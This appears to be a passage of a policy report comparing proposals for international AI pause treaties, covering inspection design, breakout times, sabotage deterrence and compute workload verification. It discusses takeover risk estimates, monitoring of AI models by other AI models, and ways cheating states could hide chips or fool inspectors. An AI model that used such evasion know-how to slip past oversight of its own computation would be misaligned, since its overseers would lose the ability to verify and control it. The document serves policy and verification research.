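### The MIRI draft: a long halt under joint control

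Scher and colleagues expect their treaty to come about gradually, and an appendix describes the stages leading up to it. The MIRI team generally favours first building the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict AI, which it calls an "Off Switch", and halting frontier work later.

Once the full agreement applied, owners would have to power off any chips that inspectors could not check, so restraint would not depend on perfect checks. Weak verification would make owners lose some computing power instead of giving them more time to train models, which would give them a good reason to help develop better checks.

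The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could later admit other powerful states. A technical body under the Council would run inspections and adjust many of the detailed rules, though the Council could veto its changes. The technical body could also test newly trained models and use the results to revise the limits.

Under the draft, a government that received a complaint would have 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself, compared with ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the Council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, take away chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, the draft permits sabotage and military strikes against projects to build superintelligence, including those of countries that never joined.

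The draft includes countries beyond the United States and China because Scher and colleagues doubt that a smaller group could maintain the halt. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China paused too, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. The halt would last until people could build superintelligence safely, which might take decades. A conference would review it every three years.

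### Plan A: pause, resume, pause again

Plan A would restart AI development much sooner. One of its lead authors, Thomas Larsen, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that progress towards superintelligence should take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so". Plan A is a recommendation, and it puts its own chance of happening at only 3 to 15 per cent. Hamamoto, of a Japanese AI consultancy, describes the stages in the most detail.

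In the story, the American president proposes a deal in 2029 and China accepts. Companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, worth about $100 million, declare their purchases. Chip factories and other suppliers declare their sales, so analysts can compare the two lists. Within a year, governments have accounted for every company with more than 2,800 H100-equivalents, or 0.001 per cent of the world's AI compute.

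Meanwhile, the parties pause all new training. Companies may keep running existing models, but each side sends inspectors to the other's data centres and installs devices that confirm no training is taking place. By the end of the year, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 per cent of AI compute, and most other countries have joined.

This is a sensible order, because a total pause is easier to check than a limit. Inspectors only have to establish that nobody is training, not judge whether a particular run is small or safe enough. But a gate set at 1 per cent still allows a lot of chips. In the story, 1 per cent of the world's compute in 2029 would be about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, more than twice what Abecassis and colleagues counted in the whole United States in October 2025.

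If the monitoring equipment takes one to two years to develop and the pause lasts about a year, development has to start before the deal. Otherwise the parties may have to choose between extending the pause and resuming with weaker checks.

Development restarts in 2030. Almost all research becomes public, so rival companies and auditors can see how each model was built. The two governments set a limit on capability and raise it together. They prefer to progress by adding chips rather than finding better methods, because they can switch off a data centre but cannot recall a leaked idea. By 2034 the world has 60 billion H100-equivalents, roughly 200 times as many as in 2029.

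Tom Davidson, an AI researcher, has criticised this build-up as "dry tinder". If the agreement collapsed, either country could quickly turn its enormous stock of chips to the research it had been holding back. The plan provides for destroying data centres in that event, but this would have to work in the middle of a crisis. In the discussion that followed AI Futures Project's announcement, one participant preferred to restrict the supply of chips heavily and let methods improve. He thought this alone might gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. It would also leave fewer chips for either side to seize if the deal failed.

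The second pause begins in 2035, when AI matches the best human experts in every field. Scientists then spend five years learning to make AI reliably pursue the goals people intend. Meanwhile, supervisors keep the systems in secured data centres, where AI models from other companies and countries monitor them.

Astral Codex Ten explains why the authors would not simply wait longer. The deal might collapse, as arms control agreements often have. A country that had hidden 1.5 per cent of its chips might gain a decisive advantage after more than a decade. Better chips and methods might eventually let someone train dangerous AI on equipment that a university could afford. They are sympathetic to an indefinite halt and say it might even be better than Plan A, but they expect it to break down within a decade or so, with less safety research done than if AI had advanced slowly.

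Hamamoto reports estimates by Eli Lifland, a co-author. Lifland thinks the chance of avoiding an AI takeover would be 72 per cent if the United States attempted Plan A from early 2029, and 25 per cent if its companies raced at nearly full speed. He is not confident in the precise numbers, and he helped write the plan he is assessing. Still, the estimates show that even the plan's supporters expect a substantial risk to remain.

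### Starting at home

In the scenario, the deal with China comes before any serious American regulation, but the team changed its mind within a month. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, suggests that it may be better to regulate American companies first and then expand the rules into an international agreement. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise a podcast interview in which Kokotajlo also favoured acting at home first and then inviting China to match.

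The August proposal starts with whatever is simplest to enforce:

1. The government temporarily stops companies from improving their most capable models, for instance by making them devote all their compute to customers.
2. Companies may resume, but must use perhaps 70 per cent of their compute for customers and 25 per cent for safety research that they publish. Alternatively, they may use AI for AI research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier.
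3. Outside assessors estimate the danger from each company, and the government sets a maximum.

According to the paper, the government could impose some restraint immediately, with little preparation. The later stages need auditors with access to the companies' internal systems and, eventually, assessors who can quantify the risk of catastrophe.

The safety requirement would also grow in stages. Companies would start by giving 5 per cent of their compute to published safety research, a share small enough that it would not matter if they spent it all on making models more capable instead. The government would raise the share to 25 per cent once the arrangement produced useful results. This applies Schelling's idea to a regulator, which takes a small risk at first to learn whether it can trust the companies.

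The final stage would still allow considerable risk. The suggested limit on each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe is roughly 1 per cent a month. With three companies at that limit, the combined risk would reach about 40 per cent in 17 months. The limit is this high because the proposal assumes that the United States would be acting alone and trying to stay ahead of China. If China adopted similar rules, the limit could be lowered.

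The United States could start by auditing its own companies without waiting for China's consent, and the auditors would gain experience that might later help with foreign inspections. But foreign governments would have to take the results on trust, because the auditors would also be American. At some point, the United States would still have to admit Chinese inspectors or give China another way to verify the results.

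### The scramble: a deal with a short life

The scramble plan would slow AI development, rather than stop it immediately, shortly before AI systems could improve themselves without effective human control. During the first two to four weeks, the president would find out how large the American lead was, what China was doing and how well intelligence agencies could detect a hidden project. Leading American companies would sign a charter that set out what they would not do and how they would check one another. The charter would be voluntary, though the government could press them to join.

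The interim deal with China would then provide about three months. By the plan's estimate, China would need 10 to 14 months to catch up if the United States stopped, because Chinese developers would have no new American models to learn from. On this estimate, a brief delay would leave most of the lead intact. Anthropic estimates a shorter lead, so an American president might be less relaxed about the delay.

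During those three months, governments would spend heavily on better verification, as they did on COVID-19 vaccines. This is the least convincing part of the plan, because Astral Codex Ten expects the equipment to take one to two years, and even a much larger team cannot negotiate access, install devices and test them all at once. A more realistic interim deal would last, and keep inspectors in place, until the new checks passed an agreed test.

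The plan explicitly leaves open who would decide when the slowdown should end, how to keep that decision from whoever would gain most from resuming or never resuming, and whether both countries could stockpile chips in the meantime. If they could, a failed three-month freeze might be followed by larger training runs than either country could have started before it.

### Who gains from the order

Much of the criticism of Plan A concerns power. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman accepts that both countries may fear uncontrolled AI, but argues that they would still disagree about who keeps the technological lead, who sets the limits, who inspects buildings with military uses and who profits afterwards.

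Plan A attracts China by giving it access to American algorithms and time to catch up. Astral Codex Ten similarly says that China is losing the race and would benefit from an enforced tie. Friedman thinks these concessions are the most likely to make the deal unacceptable in Washington. If the agreement instead preserved a decisive American lead, Beijing would regard it as containment.

According to Hamamoto, the plan would give the United States 35 per cent of compute and robots, China 20 per cent and everyone else 45 per cent. That would cut the American share of compute by more than half from its 2025 level of about 75 per cent, and raise China's by a third. Both countries would have many more chips than today because the total would grow so much, but an American president who cared mainly about staying ahead of China would still consider the plan a bad deal.

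The gains for individuals would be unequal too. In 2032, American adults would each receive $45,000 from permit fees on compute and robots, while people outside the United States would average $1,200. The paper describes this as a concession to political reality rather than a fair outcome.

These numbers resolve part of Friedman's objection but leave open why either government would accept them. The order of the steps makes this problem worse, because the United States would open its research to China in 2030, and China would keep what it learned even if it left the agreement in 2031. An American negotiator would probably want something equally lasting in return at the same stage. The MIRI draft avoids this exchange by restricting research instead of publishing it, though Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would also give up the American lead.

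### Gates and vetoes

Gates protect a party from making its next cut while the other makes none. But they also let either party stop the process by delaying its own step, refusing inspectors or insisting that the evidence is not good enough. In the MIRI draft, the Executive Council can amend the agreement only by consensus, so the United States, China and every new member would each have a veto.

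Smaller steps make cheating less attractive, but they also add gates at which the agreement can fail. Suppose the process has a one-in-ten chance of stopping at each gate for reasons unrelated to cheating, such as an election or a trade dispute. The three-round schedule has two gates between its cuts, so the chance of completing it is 0.9², or 81 per cent. The seven-round schedule has six gates, so the chance falls to 53 per cent.

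A veto preserves whatever situation exists when a party uses it. If the parties build verification first, either can reject the new checks and the race continues. If they freeze first, and the freeze lasts until both agree to change it, a veto leaves the freeze in place. Anyone who worries mainly about a race therefore has reason to prefer freezing first. But a government also has good reason not to enter a freeze that its rival could prolong forever.

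Under the Iran nuclear deal, if a participant complained of serious non-compliance, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could block that vote, so Russia and China could not use their vetoes to protect Iran. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, and the sanctions came back. An AI agreement could likewise restore a training pause automatically when one side reported a serious breach. But that would let either side halt the other's work with an unfounded accusation, so someone would have to judge the complaint.

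One weakness of Plan A, raised in the forum critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, is that it lacks procedures for making decisions. The two governments raise the capability ceiling together, so if China thought the next level was safe and the United States did not, the ceiling would stay where it was. The side that wanted to go faster would then have less and less reason to remain in the agreement.

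Fixed dates are one alternative. The deadlines in the Chemical Weapons Convention ran from the day it took effect, and no member had to certify that a rival had finished its last step. That kept the process moving, but one country could destroy its weapons on time while another fell behind. For AI, negotiators could set dates for steps that the parties can easily undo, such as sealing chips. They could require certification that the previous step is finished before steps that are hard to undo, such as destroying chips or publishing research.

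## How much cheating would matter, and how fast it must be found

When inspectors certify that a country has finished a step, they can say only that any undeclared chips are probably too few to matter, not that there are none. The parties must therefore first agree on what would matter. A significant violation is a breach large enough to change the balance between them or to create the danger that the agreement exists to prevent. Inspectors must also find such a breach in time. How long they have depends on the breakout time, which is how long a party would need to regain a prohibited capability once it decided to break the agreement.

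### The nuclear yardsticks

Nuclear inspectors have worked with similar ideas since the 1970s. The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. It also gives estimated conversion times, meaning the time needed to turn each material into the metal parts of a weapon.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
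|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg of plutonium | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

Inspectors can use these times to plan how often to check. With monthly visits, they might discover a theft of low-enriched uranium early enough, but would often discover a theft of plutonium metal too late. The estimates are cautious because they assume the cheater has already built its workshops, tested its methods and made the rest of the bomb.

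A state could divert a significant quantity of nuclear material all at once or remove a little at a time. Frequent checks help catch a sudden diversion, but inspectors may detect a gradual one only when they add up the accounts over a longer period. Someone hiding AI chips could likewise divert a whole shipment or keep back a few chips from each delivery.

*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* describes how the nuclear figures came about. An advisory group decided that the IAEA needed numbers for the significant quantity, the detection time, and the probabilities of detection and false alarm. In 1977 it submitted estimates as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements. The IAEA says that absolute assurance is impossible. It tries to offer credible assurance and to deter states through the risk of early detection.

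### From chips to training time

For AI, the nearest thing to a conversion time is the length of a training run:

training time = FLOP needed ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation)

The table compares the ceiling in the MIRI draft with a frontier run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Its figures are based on an assumed top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip and 40 per cent utilisation, the share of that speed a chip achieves in practice.

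| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 2,500 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 40 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 4 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 145 days |
| 1,000,000 | 42 minutes | 14 days |

Suppose negotiators want at least a year to discover a secret training run. If they are worried about runs of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a significant quantity would be about 40,000 chips. If they are worried about runs of 10²⁴ FLOP, it would be about 80. They therefore have to decide which models are dangerous before they can say how many hidden chips would matter, and inspectors would find it much harder to detect 80 chips than 40,000.

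Breakout can take longer than the training run, since a cheating party may also have to collect chips, connect them and recover from failed attempts. It can take less time if the party kept an older model, which might only need further training. 100,000 chips would reach the MIRI draft's limit for such training, 10²³ FLOP, in about 40 minutes.

Better methods also shorten breakout time, and they can give a cheat a reason to wait. Suppose a party hides 10,000 chips and the compute needed to train its model falls threefold each year. If it starts training at once, it finishes in four years. If it leaves the chips switched off for 16 months, it can train an equally good model in 11 months and finish in 27 months overall. The chips would draw no power and give off no heat during those 16 months, so inspectors who look only for signs of activity might have less than a year to find them.

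### The 16-chip line

The formula also explains the MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside declared buildings, since a forbidden run on a cluster of that size would take years. The table gives five years, while Scher and colleagues estimate two because they assume 50 per cent utilisation and a less precise number format that doubles the chips' speed.

A lower limit would leave a wider margin, but smaller clusters are harder to find. Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly for that reason, though they say the limit might have to fall to 8. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty similarly left out underground nuclear tests, which were difficult to detect.

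A cheat might combine many small clusters. A hundred groups of 16 chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 18 days if they could train one model together. The draft therefore treats chips as a single cluster if they are in the same place, have fast connections between machines or work together on one task. It also forbids owners to rotate chips among sites to avoid monitoring. But governments need only make "reasonable efforts" to track chip sales and detect new clusters, because Scher and colleagues expect few other chips to remain once owners have declared the large clusters. If they are wrong, small purchases could add up to a significant number of chips without any one buyer looking suspicious.

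### Why deep cuts need tighter checks

A hidden stock also matters more when everyone else has less. Suppose the larger party declares 75 units of compute and the smaller declares 15, roughly the American and Chinese shares in 2025. The smaller party hides another 3 units. Both then cut their declared stocks by the same percentage.

| Cut | Larger party | Smaller party, declared | Smaller party, actual | Actual ratio |
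|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 15 | 18 | 4.2 to 1 |
| 50% | 37.5 | 7.5 | 10.5 | 3.6 to 1 |
| 80% | 15 | 3 | 6 | 2.5 to 1 |
| 95% | 3.75 | 0.75 | 3.75 | 1 to 1 |
| 99% | 0.75 | 0.15 | 3.15 | 1 to 4.2 |

After a 50 per cent cut, the hidden units hardly matter, because the larger party still has more than three times as much as its rival. After a 95 per cent cut, both sides have 3.75 units, and the larger party has lost its whole lead without knowing it. To be sure of keeping three times as much as its rival, it could tolerate 5 hidden units after the 50 per cent cut but only half a unit after the 95 per cent cut, so its inspectors would have to become ten times as good at finding hidden chips.

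The smaller party also has reason to worry. If the larger party hid 3 units, a 95 per cent cut would leave it with 6.75 units against the smaller party's 0.75, a ratio of nine to one instead of five to one.

This calculation concerns the balance between the parties, but if the fear is that any country might build an uncontrollable AI, the ratio matters less than the number of hidden chips. A hidden stock of 100,000 H100-equivalents could complete a 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run in 145 days, whether the declared stocks had fallen by half or by 95 per cent.

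Scher and colleagues argue that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, and for a pause this is a better measure than the share of all chips, which supporters of Plan A mostly use. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate that governments could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and Rodriguez and Cox say that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. That is plausible while the open projects are running, but during the first pause only a cheat would be training. A cheat who ran a hundredth of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that the scenario tolerates could finish the same run in 17 months.

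### When cheating is a bad bet

Inspectors who miss many breaches can still deter them. Let p be the chance that they find a breach in time to stop it. In the simplest inspection game, as game theorists call this kind of problem, a party that gets away with cheating makes a gain, while one that gets caught pays a penalty instead. Cheating is a bad bet if:

p × penalty > (1 − p) × gain

If cheating gains 10 when undetected and incurs a penalty of 30 when detected, the probability of detection, p, must exceed 25 per cent for a cheat to expect a loss. A cheat can expect to gain 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 if p is 20 per cent, and to lose 2 if p is 30 per cent.

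A long breakout time raises p because it gives inspectors more chances to detect the cheating. Suppose a monthly check has a one-in-ten chance of exposing a hidden data centre. A run on 100,000 chips lasts about five months, so inspectors would have a 41 per cent chance of catching it, which is enough to deter the cheat in this example. A run on a million chips would finish within two weeks, leaving time for one check at most. A run on 10,000 chips would take four years and would almost certainly be found.

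If a visit always exposed a breach, inspectors would also need to visit each site only slightly more than a quarter of the time, provided that the owner could not predict when. Keeping this up is difficult because successful deterrence leads to years of expensive visits that find nothing, and a government looking for savings may then cut visits until cheating is worthwhile again.

The gain is also unlikely to stay at 10, because deep cuts make a hidden stock more valuable. With the same penalty, a gain of 30 raises the necessary p to 50 per cent, and a gain of 90 raises it to 75 per cent. If successful cheating would bring a permanent advantage over every rival, perhaps no realistic penalty would be large enough.

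### False alarms

Inspectors may also wrongly accuse an honest party. If they do so 10 per cent of the time and the penalty follows automatically, an honest party loses 3 on average. Cheating is then less bad by comparison, so p has to exceed 32.5 per cent to deter it.

False alarms are especially troublesome when real breaches are rare. Suppose inspectors test 100 sites, one of which is breaking the rules, with a test that detects 90 per cent of breaches and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest sites. It will probably flag the guilty site, but also about five honest ones, so an alarm has only a 15 per cent chance of being right. If a second, independent test of the same accuracy also flags a site, the chance that it is guilty rises to 77 per cent. A first alarm therefore justifies another inspection, but is very weak grounds for sanctions or an attack. But the second test uses up some of the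 breakout time.

### Would anyone carry out the penalty?

A cheat must also consider whether the others will act on what they find. If they do nothing, it keeps its gain despite being caught. Let c be the chance that they stop it and impose the penalty. With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 30, cheating is a bad bet only if:

p × c > 25 per cent

If there is an even chance that the other parties will respond to a detected breach, inspectors must find more than half of breaches to deter cheating. Even perfect inspection will not deter it if the chance of a response is below 25 per cent. Beyond a certain point, negotiators may gain more from making a response more credible than from buying better sensors.

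These figures are illustrative. The IAEA expects better detection to strengthen deterrence, but it calls the level of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable". Nobody knows how much a government would value a lead in AI, and officials in the same government might disagree.

### Resuming development

A government's simplest response to a breach is to take back whatever it has given up. It needs nobody's permission to do this and will probably want to if it feels betrayed, so the threat is easy to believe. Iran did much the same when it expanded enrichment after the United States left the nuclear deal.

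The threat works best if the cuts are easy to reverse. A party that has sealed a million chips can restart them and complete the run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about two weeks, while a party that has destroyed them may wait years for replacements. But reversible cuts shorten the cheat's breakout time just as much. One compromise would be to destroy most chips and let each side keep a sealed reserve about as large as the stock that inspectors might have missed. France proposed similar small security stocks during the chemical weapons negotiations.

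If the parties stopped because they feared losing control of AI, resuming development also brings back that danger, and a race between two of them could be worse than one secret project. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders may have to weigh the risk that a covert project succeeds against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. A cheating party might count on their reluctance to resume development.

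### Penalties in the MIRI draft

Under the MIRI draft, an accused government would have five days to explain itself before the Executive Council imposed any penalty. If the Council then ordered an inspection, the government would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. Even if the Council decided immediately, this could take six days, which is short compared with a 145-day run but too long to stop a large declared data centre from passing 10²⁴ FLOP overnight.

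The Council might also never decide, because the United States and China could each veto an inspection of its own territory or a finding against itself. The draft partly makes up for this by letting a country with credible evidence use sabotage or military force on its own. That country would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and what would make it stop. The other parties promise in advance not to treat a measured attack as a provocation or retaliate against it. A nuclear power that had just lost a data centre to a missile would find that promise hard to keep, particularly if it believed the accusation was false.

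A party could leave the agreement openly instead of cheating. To keep withdrawal from becoming a legal route to breakout, the draft requires 12 months' notice and makes the departing country give up or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment before it leaves. But a country that leaves because it wants more advanced AI is the least likely to surrender its chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the precedent of North Korea, which withdrew from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions.

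### Plan A's switches and foreign data centres

Plan A is meant to allow retaliation without war, an arrangement *AI 2040* calls "mutually assured compute destruction". If the deal collapsed, the two countries would destroy the chips added since it began. Each could control remote switches in the other's new data centres. They could also put new data centres in third countries. For example, the United States could build in Mongolia and China in Canada. Each side could then destroy the other's chips without bombing its home territory and, ideally, without killing anyone.

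The plan itself allows a 200-fold build-up in computing capacity between 2029 and 2034. If a country's own capacity grew in proportion, a training run that took 145 days at the start would take about 17 hours by the end. Destroying the new chips would return the breakout time to roughly what it was before the build-up.

It would also turn a moderate reduction into an extremely deep one, which would create the same problem as the 95 per cent cut. The switches would not reach undeclared chips. If a cheat had hidden 1 per cent of all the compute in 2034, it would have about 600 million H100-equivalents, compared with around 280 million in the whole world in 2029. After the destruction, it would own more than everyone else put together. The plan could prevent this by tracking every new chip from the factory, so that the hidden stock stayed at about 1 per cent of the 2029 total, but this means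 that its safety in a crisis depends on years of nearly flawless control over production.

Friedman objects that the plan credits America with "Chinese-style command over industry" and China with "American-style auditability", though neither country has shown that it can acquire the other's strengths. To install the switches, Washington would have to make private companies accept a device that would let Beijing destroy their property, and Beijing would have to let foreigners verify switches in buildings that might have military uses. Friedman also points out that outside evaluators can supply expertise but not legal authority or a procedure for settling disputes. Someone would still have to decide whether a breach was serious enough to justify using the switches.

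A switch also creates dangers, because a hacker might trigger it or a government might threaten to use it in a quarrel over Taiwan or trade. In the scenario, only 8 per cent of Americans still have paid work by the mid-2030s, so shutting down the data centres would stop much of the economy. A penalty that severe would make a careful leader hesitate to impose it, especially if the other side can respond in kind. Political opinion could also shift. Semafor reports criticism of Plan A from accelerationists, who reject the idea that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity. A president who agreed with them would see little reason to destroy valuable data centres.

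Foreign sites raise a different problem, because the host government could seize the chips, cut off their electricity or demand more in return for letting them stay. It would also have to accept that another country might attack a building on its soil, and its people would reasonably ask how anyone could guarantee that the building would be empty.

### The threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states can deter one another without such arrangements. They expect rivals to sabotage any country's bid for dominance through AI, and they call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think it already describes the leading powers' position.

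The paper argues that a rival's superintelligence would endanger everyone if the rival lost control of it, and that a rival who kept control may be able to dominate everyone else. Other states therefore have a strong reason to stop the project and, the paper claims, fairly easy ways to do so. They can start with espionage and move on to covert interference with training, open cyberattacks on cooling or power systems, and finally missiles. Burying a data centre would offer limited protection, since the project would still be exposed to hackers and disloyal staff. It would also make construction take three to five times as long and cost far more.

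Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary moratorium. They think states would break a treaty that wasn't backed by the threat of force, and that without verification each side would keep working because it suspected the other of working in secret. But they want verification as a complement to sabotage. The threat of an attack gives a state leverage to demand inspections, and inspections help attackers spare data centres that only serve customers. They also suggest joint off-switches, which would bring their proposal close to Plan A.

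The threat has one advantage over a treaty penalty, because no council has to approve it. But it still depends on p, since a state cannot sabotage a project it has not found. The threat also gives states a reason to hide their data centres. This conflicts with the MIRI draft, which would collect chips in declared buildings partly because rivals could disable them there more easily. An air force could also use the inspectors' list of these buildings to choose its targets.

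Secret sabotage may also fail to deter because the victim may not recognise it as a warning. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs often go wrong in unpredictable ways, so an attacker could disguise its work as an ordinary fault. The victim might then fix the supposed fault and continue. An open attack is a clearer warning, but the victim may retaliate. The paper proposes that rivals agree in advance on what each step up the ladder means, and that they build data centres away from cities. This could prevent some misunderstandings, but rivals could still disagree about what counts as a bid for dominance, because a training run that one government considers routine might look intolerable to another.

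Iran's nuclear programme is an imperfect test of how much sabotage can achieve. The Stuxnet cyberattack, reportedly by the United States and Israel, destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges in 2010, but Iran still had about 19,000 installed before it cut them back under the nuclear deal. The attack may have delayed the programme, but it did not end it. Sabotage of an AI project would also have to come before the developer finished training and copied the weights elsewhere, because destroying the data centre after that would leave the model intact.

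## Checking what declared data centres are doing

Under the plans described so far, most AI chips would keep running in declared data centres. An inspector who counts 100,000 chips in one can work out how quickly the chips could train a model, but not whether they are training one. Inspectors need workload verification to find out, and operators will accept it only if it does not expose their models, code or customers to a rival.

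*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, divides the task in two. Inspectors must check that the uses an operator declares are real and follow the rules, and that the operator has not left out any large use. Suppose a company reports that a data centre spent March serving customers with an approved model. Inspectors would check that this model produced the replies and that it met the conditions for approval. They would also check that serving customers accounts for all the chips, because a third of them might have been training another model. Searching for undeclared data centres is a separate task.

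The RAND paper covers uses of thousands of chips over several months. It therefore leaves out training runs as small as the MIRI draft's limit, which 1,000 chips would reach in under a month.

### Records, samples and chip time

The operator first commits to a record of what the chips did. It keeps the record and gives inspectors only a hash of each piece, a short code calculated from the data. Inspectors cannot reconstruct a customer's conversation from a hash. But if the operator later changes a single character, the hash no longer matches, so the operator has to decide what the record says before it knows which pieces inspectors will check.

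Inspectors then choose some pieces at random. The operator supplies the original data to computers that both sides accept, which repeat the calculation with the declared model and compare the results. If a fraction p of the records is false and inspectors check n of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Records checked | If 1% are false | If 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
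| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

The number of checks needed does not depend on the size of the data centre, which keeps the method affordable. Suppose an operator with 100,000 chips secretly trained a model on 1,000 of them and covered this with false records of ordinary work. About 1 per cent of its records would be false, and 300 checks a day would probably expose the training run on the first day, four weeks before it reached 10²⁴ FLOP. These figures come from *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, by Naci Cankaya of MIRI.

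But sampling cannot find work that has no record, so inspectors also have to account for the chips' time. A group of 100 chips has 2,400 chip-hours in a day. If the declared jobs need 1,900, inspectors must confirm that the chips were idle for the other 500. The operator could also hide another 380 chip-hours by claiming that its jobs took 20 per cent longer than they really did. Inspectors therefore need their own estimate of how efficiently a given job can run, which Baker and colleagues list among the unsolved research problems.

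Inspectors can test whether a machine is idle by filling its memory with random data and then requesting pieces of it at unpredictable times. A machine that has deleted the data to make room for a hidden job cannot return the pieces in time. According to Cankaya, filling the working memory of a few hundred chips would take tens of minutes, so inspectors could do this only occasionally.

### Six sources of evidence

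Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle confirm compliance without the others.

| Layer | What inspectors must trust | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside the chips | The chip's designer and manufacturer | Years away for rivals; owners might have to replace existing chips |
| Network taps, which read the data passing between chips | The installation and the tap's own electronics | Can be added to existing chips, but needs development |
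| Sensors that measure power and other physical signals | The sensors, their seals and the analysis | Can be added to existing chips; early tests in 2026 |
| Whistleblower programmes | That someone who knows of a breach will report it | Available soon |
| Interviews with staff | That inspectors can recognise a lie | Available soon |
| National intelligence | The inspecting state's own agencies | Already in use |

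A chip that logs its own work could give the most precise account of a data centre's activity. Many chips already have security features of this kind, but these features protect a customer who trusts the manufacturer. China would have little reason to believe an American chip's log if it suspected that American intelligence had tampered with the design, and the United States would have the same doubt about a Chinese chip.

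Taps and sensors avoid this problem because inspectors can bring their own. The inspectors must still make sure that nobody bypasses a tap or interferes with a sensor, which requires guards, seals and repeated visits.

Relying on whistleblowers requires no new technology. A large training run occupies many engineers, any of whom might talk, but a government could pick a small and loyal team for a secret run. An intelligence agency may also be unable to show other countries its evidence without revealing how it got it.

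Baker and colleagues found a plausible solution to every problem they identified, but they expect that operators could circumvent the layers based on chips, taps and sensors until there has been substantial progress. An agreement reached now would therefore rely mainly on people for verification.

Harack reaches a similar conclusion. Some AI agreements, such as one to pool resources for a shared project, are rated verifiable today. Rules on data-centre computations are rated unverifiable now but verifiable after five years of serious effort, though the study also says "a few years" might be enough. Funding would go to simple monitoring devices for data centres and a jointly verified data centre where both sides could run confidential checks. The study expects only limited verification of AI-enabled weapons even after five years.

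The Oxford estimate is cautious because it assumes that developers can train a model across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, that methods improve quickly, and that inspectors must also check secret military and intelligence work. A treaty that covered only the largest commercial data centres might be verifiable sooner. Astral Codex Ten's forecast of one to two years for Plan A's monitoring equipment is therefore optimistic but does not contradict the Oxford estimate.

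### A design for rivals with little trust

Cankaya proposes a system that both sides could add to existing data centres. The design assumes that the operator's government is helping the operator to cheat and that the inspecting government wants to steal the operator's secrets. Neither side would accept a chip made by the other, even after inspecting it, because researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip without adding parts or changing its layout. Each side therefore relies on its own computers. The only parts they both have to trust are simple ones such as optical fibres, which they can examine under a microscope.

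The system would check a customer's request as follows:

1. A tap reads the request and the reply as they pass in and out of a group of chips, and sends out only their hashes.
2. A splitter copies the tap's outgoing signal, so the operator can confirm that it contains nothing else.
3. Later, the inspectors choose some hashes at random, and the operator brings the matching data into a sealed room inside its own data centre.
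4. Three separate sets of computers, one trusted by the operator, one by the inspectors and one by a third party, re-run the request.
5. If all three agree, the room releases a very short result. If they disagree, it releases nothing and the two sides investigate.

The fast chips that re-run the model don't need to be trustworthy, because a small, simple computer sends them the customer's request but not the reply the operator claims to have produced. A sabotaged chip would therefore not have the answer it needs to fake.

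Confidentiality would still have gaps. The inspectors' computers could be programmed to disagree, and each disagreement would leak one bit of information to the outside, so the parties would have to agree on how many disagreements to tolerate. An operator might also smuggle data past the taps by radio or through the power lines, so the building would need filters, shielding or jammers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a similar tap, whose hashes come from processors that check one another. The paper covers what the chips did and whether any of their use is unaccounted for, but not whether the declared work follows the rules.

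Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10 per cent of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the sealed room. They let an operator demonstrate that it ran a calculation correctly without revealing the data. One such proof, for a model with 13 billion weights, took about 13 minutes on one chip. At that speed, an operator with 200,000 chips could set aside 100 to prove about 11,000 requests a day, or one in 1.6 million. If all the proofs succeeded, inspectors could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of the day's requests broke the rules. For a model 100 times larger, the same assurance would take about 1,000 chips. However, current proofs do not exactly reproduce the rounding errors of AI chips.

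No one has built the complete system yet. Engineers still have to find out whether simple splitters work reliably on the fastest optical links, and how to install the taps securely.

### The dispute over re-running and false alarms

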